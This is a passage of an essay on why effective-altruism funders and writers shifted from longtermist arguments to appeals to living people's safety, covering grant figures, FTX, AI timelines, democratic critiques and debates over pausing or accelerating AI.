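The dates don't fit well with the idea that money followed the new argument. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) reports that grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, when the portfolio still had its longtermist name. They hardly grew in 2023, when the portfolio was renamed. Large increases came later, as AI advanced and Coefficient Giving hired more staff.

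The split between causes has also changed less than the totals. Through 2022, about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to longtermist areas and 70% to global health and wellbeing, which includes animal welfare (Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*). In 2025, the two areas in the table received $416 million, or about 40% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. The categories don't match exactly, so the real change could be somewhat larger or smaller.

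The growth in AI grants also did not take money from the world's poorest people. For 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. It expects far more philanthropic money in the coming years, partly from fortunes made in AI, and wants organisations in several fields to be ready to use it.

### Why the argument changed

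Barnes (November 2023) guessed in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that the new names were almost entirely public relations. He felt it was somewhat deceptive to recruit people for one reason while wanting them to act for another. He also found it disorienting that a community that had promoted longtermism so enthusiastically in 2022 was dropping the word with so little explanation.

This change began before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Nanda and Alexander had published their arguments months earlier, and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, told Barnes that she had drafted her own case for talking less about longtermism in the summer of 2022. The collapse may still have made organisations keener to adopt the change. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major funder of longtermist projects through the FTX Future Fund, and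 the exposure of his fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism.

There is better evidence that FTX affected spending. Berger said Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse more than halved the money he expected for catastrophic risks, so better projects went unfunded and each additional dollar became more valuable. He also wanted more independence from effective altruism as a community and brand. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy gave FTX as the reason for the portfolio's new name, but an organisation has little incentive to publicise such a reason.

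Of the explanations for this move, shorter timelines have the most support in the funders' own accounts. Zabel said they had strengthened her preference for talking about catastrophic risks. Berger, who used to doubt that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, wrote in 2026 that people with short timelines had made more accurate predictions than he had. Shorter timelines explain the urgency of 2025 and 2026 particularly well, but they explain the original argument less well, since the forecast Alexander used in 2022 gave even odds that advanced AI would not arrive until 2052.

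Some people in the field also wanted a name that described them. A technical AI safety researcher told Barnes that she was not a longtermist and expected more people like her to join. A researcher at Giving What We Can said its new category was meant to include donors with different motives, and that it would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists. For these organisations, the broader name covered the interests of living people as well as those of future generations.

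Nobody in this exchange knew whether the new language worked better. David Moss of Rethink Priorities said he knew of no study that had tested it directly, and that message tests often produce surprising results. If the organisations changed their language mainly to improve public relations, they did so on very little evidence.

### Whether longtermism represents most people's values

Critics had also attacked the older argument on philosophical and democratic grounds. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe the dominant way of studying existential risk as a "techno-utopian approach" made up of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism, and transhumanism, which values exploring new forms of life beyond present-day humanity. They find elements of it in *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*.

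Cremer and Kemp object mainly to the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's early definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology possible. A world where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to reject this comparison.

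They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they think it is dangerous to let a small group's values determine which risks matter when philosophers disagree and the decisions affect everyone. They would separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the question of what would make it bad, and use surveys and public deliberation to help answer the second.

Some of Cremer and Kemp's evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs, but philosophers are not the public, and longtermism does not require utilitarianism. They reply that the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is still weak. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men, but it did not measure how many people outside the association share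 its hopes.

Evidence about ordinary people's views of future generations is mixed. Cremer and Kemp report that Caviola and colleagues found support for adding future people in some contexts but not in others. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, people's answers also depended heavily on what the researchers prompted them to think about. Many people seem to have no settled opinion until someone asks them the question in a particular way.

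These results count against treating the total view as common sense, but they don't show that most people care only about those now alive. One of the most popular messages in the Rethink Priorities tests called for a good future for "the children of their children". The public may well hold a view in between, with strong concern for the next few generations and much less for people in the year 30,000. Such a view would favour longer delays than Bostrom's models for existing people do, but not the very long delays that maxipok supports.

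Talking about living people answers part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism, because almost everyone wants to avoid being killed, but it doesn't address their complaint about who makes the decisions. In 2025, about four-fifths of the money that Coefficient Giving directed still came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Campaigners, accelerationists and AI companies

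By 2025 and 2026, both supporters and opponents of faster AI development were appealing to the interests of people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning that can alarm readers who have no theory about unborn generations. Barnett bases his case for faster AI on what living people would gain.

Amodei's 2026 statements on pacing AI fall between these positions, since he wants to protect both the patients AI might cure and everyone a misaligned system would endanger. He also wants to protect political freedom, because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Longtermists could share this fear, since such states might use AI to make their rule permanent.

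All three arguments can persuade someone who gives no weight to the distant future. They reach different conclusions because Yudkowsky and Soares consider the danger overwhelming, Barnett considers it very low, and Amodei expects a modest delay to help. A politician who promised to put living people first could therefore defend any of these policies.

The public argument has become "you might die," while many longtermists, as Hutchinson observed, have begun to worry more about who will hold power. The risk of death is easier to explain, but it covers less of what these longtermists want to prevent.

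### What the newer argument leaves out

Barnes pointed to Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, but more than 100 times worse if future people also count and the survivors of the first would rebuild, with a trillion good lives to follow.

Other participants in the thread saw an advantage in paying less attention to this difference. One noted that it is much easier to imagine a virus killing half of humanity than one that kills every person in every bunker and remote village. If survivable disasters are far more likely, focusing narrowly on extinction neglects most of the danger. Another replied that a disaster could ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, because a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable for a long time. A third thought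 Alexander's and Nanda's slogan was misleading when used by people who cared only about disasters that left almost nobody alive.

Preventing catastrophe also doesn't ensure a good future. Barnes argued that a longtermist should care whether humanity achieves 1% or 99% of its potential, and the category "global catastrophic risks" doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. It also leaves out research on values and institutions that isn't tied to a particular disaster, and obscures the worry that survival might make things worse, which is held by people focused on suffering.

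Barnes was concerned about what recruits would do if the evidence changed. Work on AI risk might turn out to be worthwhile only on longtermist grounds, and longtermism might turn out to be false. In that case, people who had learned to compare causes impartially would move to global health or animal welfare, but those who had learned only that AI is dangerous might keep working on it. Nanda had accepted a similar objection to his own proposal, that a movement built on it might miss the next important cause, but he thought the risk was worth taking, at least in introductory material.

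The most serious difficulty, which MacAskill raised, is that concern for living people can favour faster AI development. In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI could make existing people's lives more than 1,000 times better by making them radically longer and greatly improving their experiences, so preventing a catastrophe would be extremely valuable even if nobody else counted. But he added that for someone who cares only about experiences fairly similar to today's, speeding up AI might plausibly do more good than reducing its risks.

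Bostrom's models for existing people mostly favour much shorter delays than his earlier argument from future generations did. An advocate who wants a twenty-year pause and mentions only people alive today has to show that the risk is high and that safety research will lower it substantially. Otherwise, the audience can accept the moral argument and reasonably ask for AI sooner.
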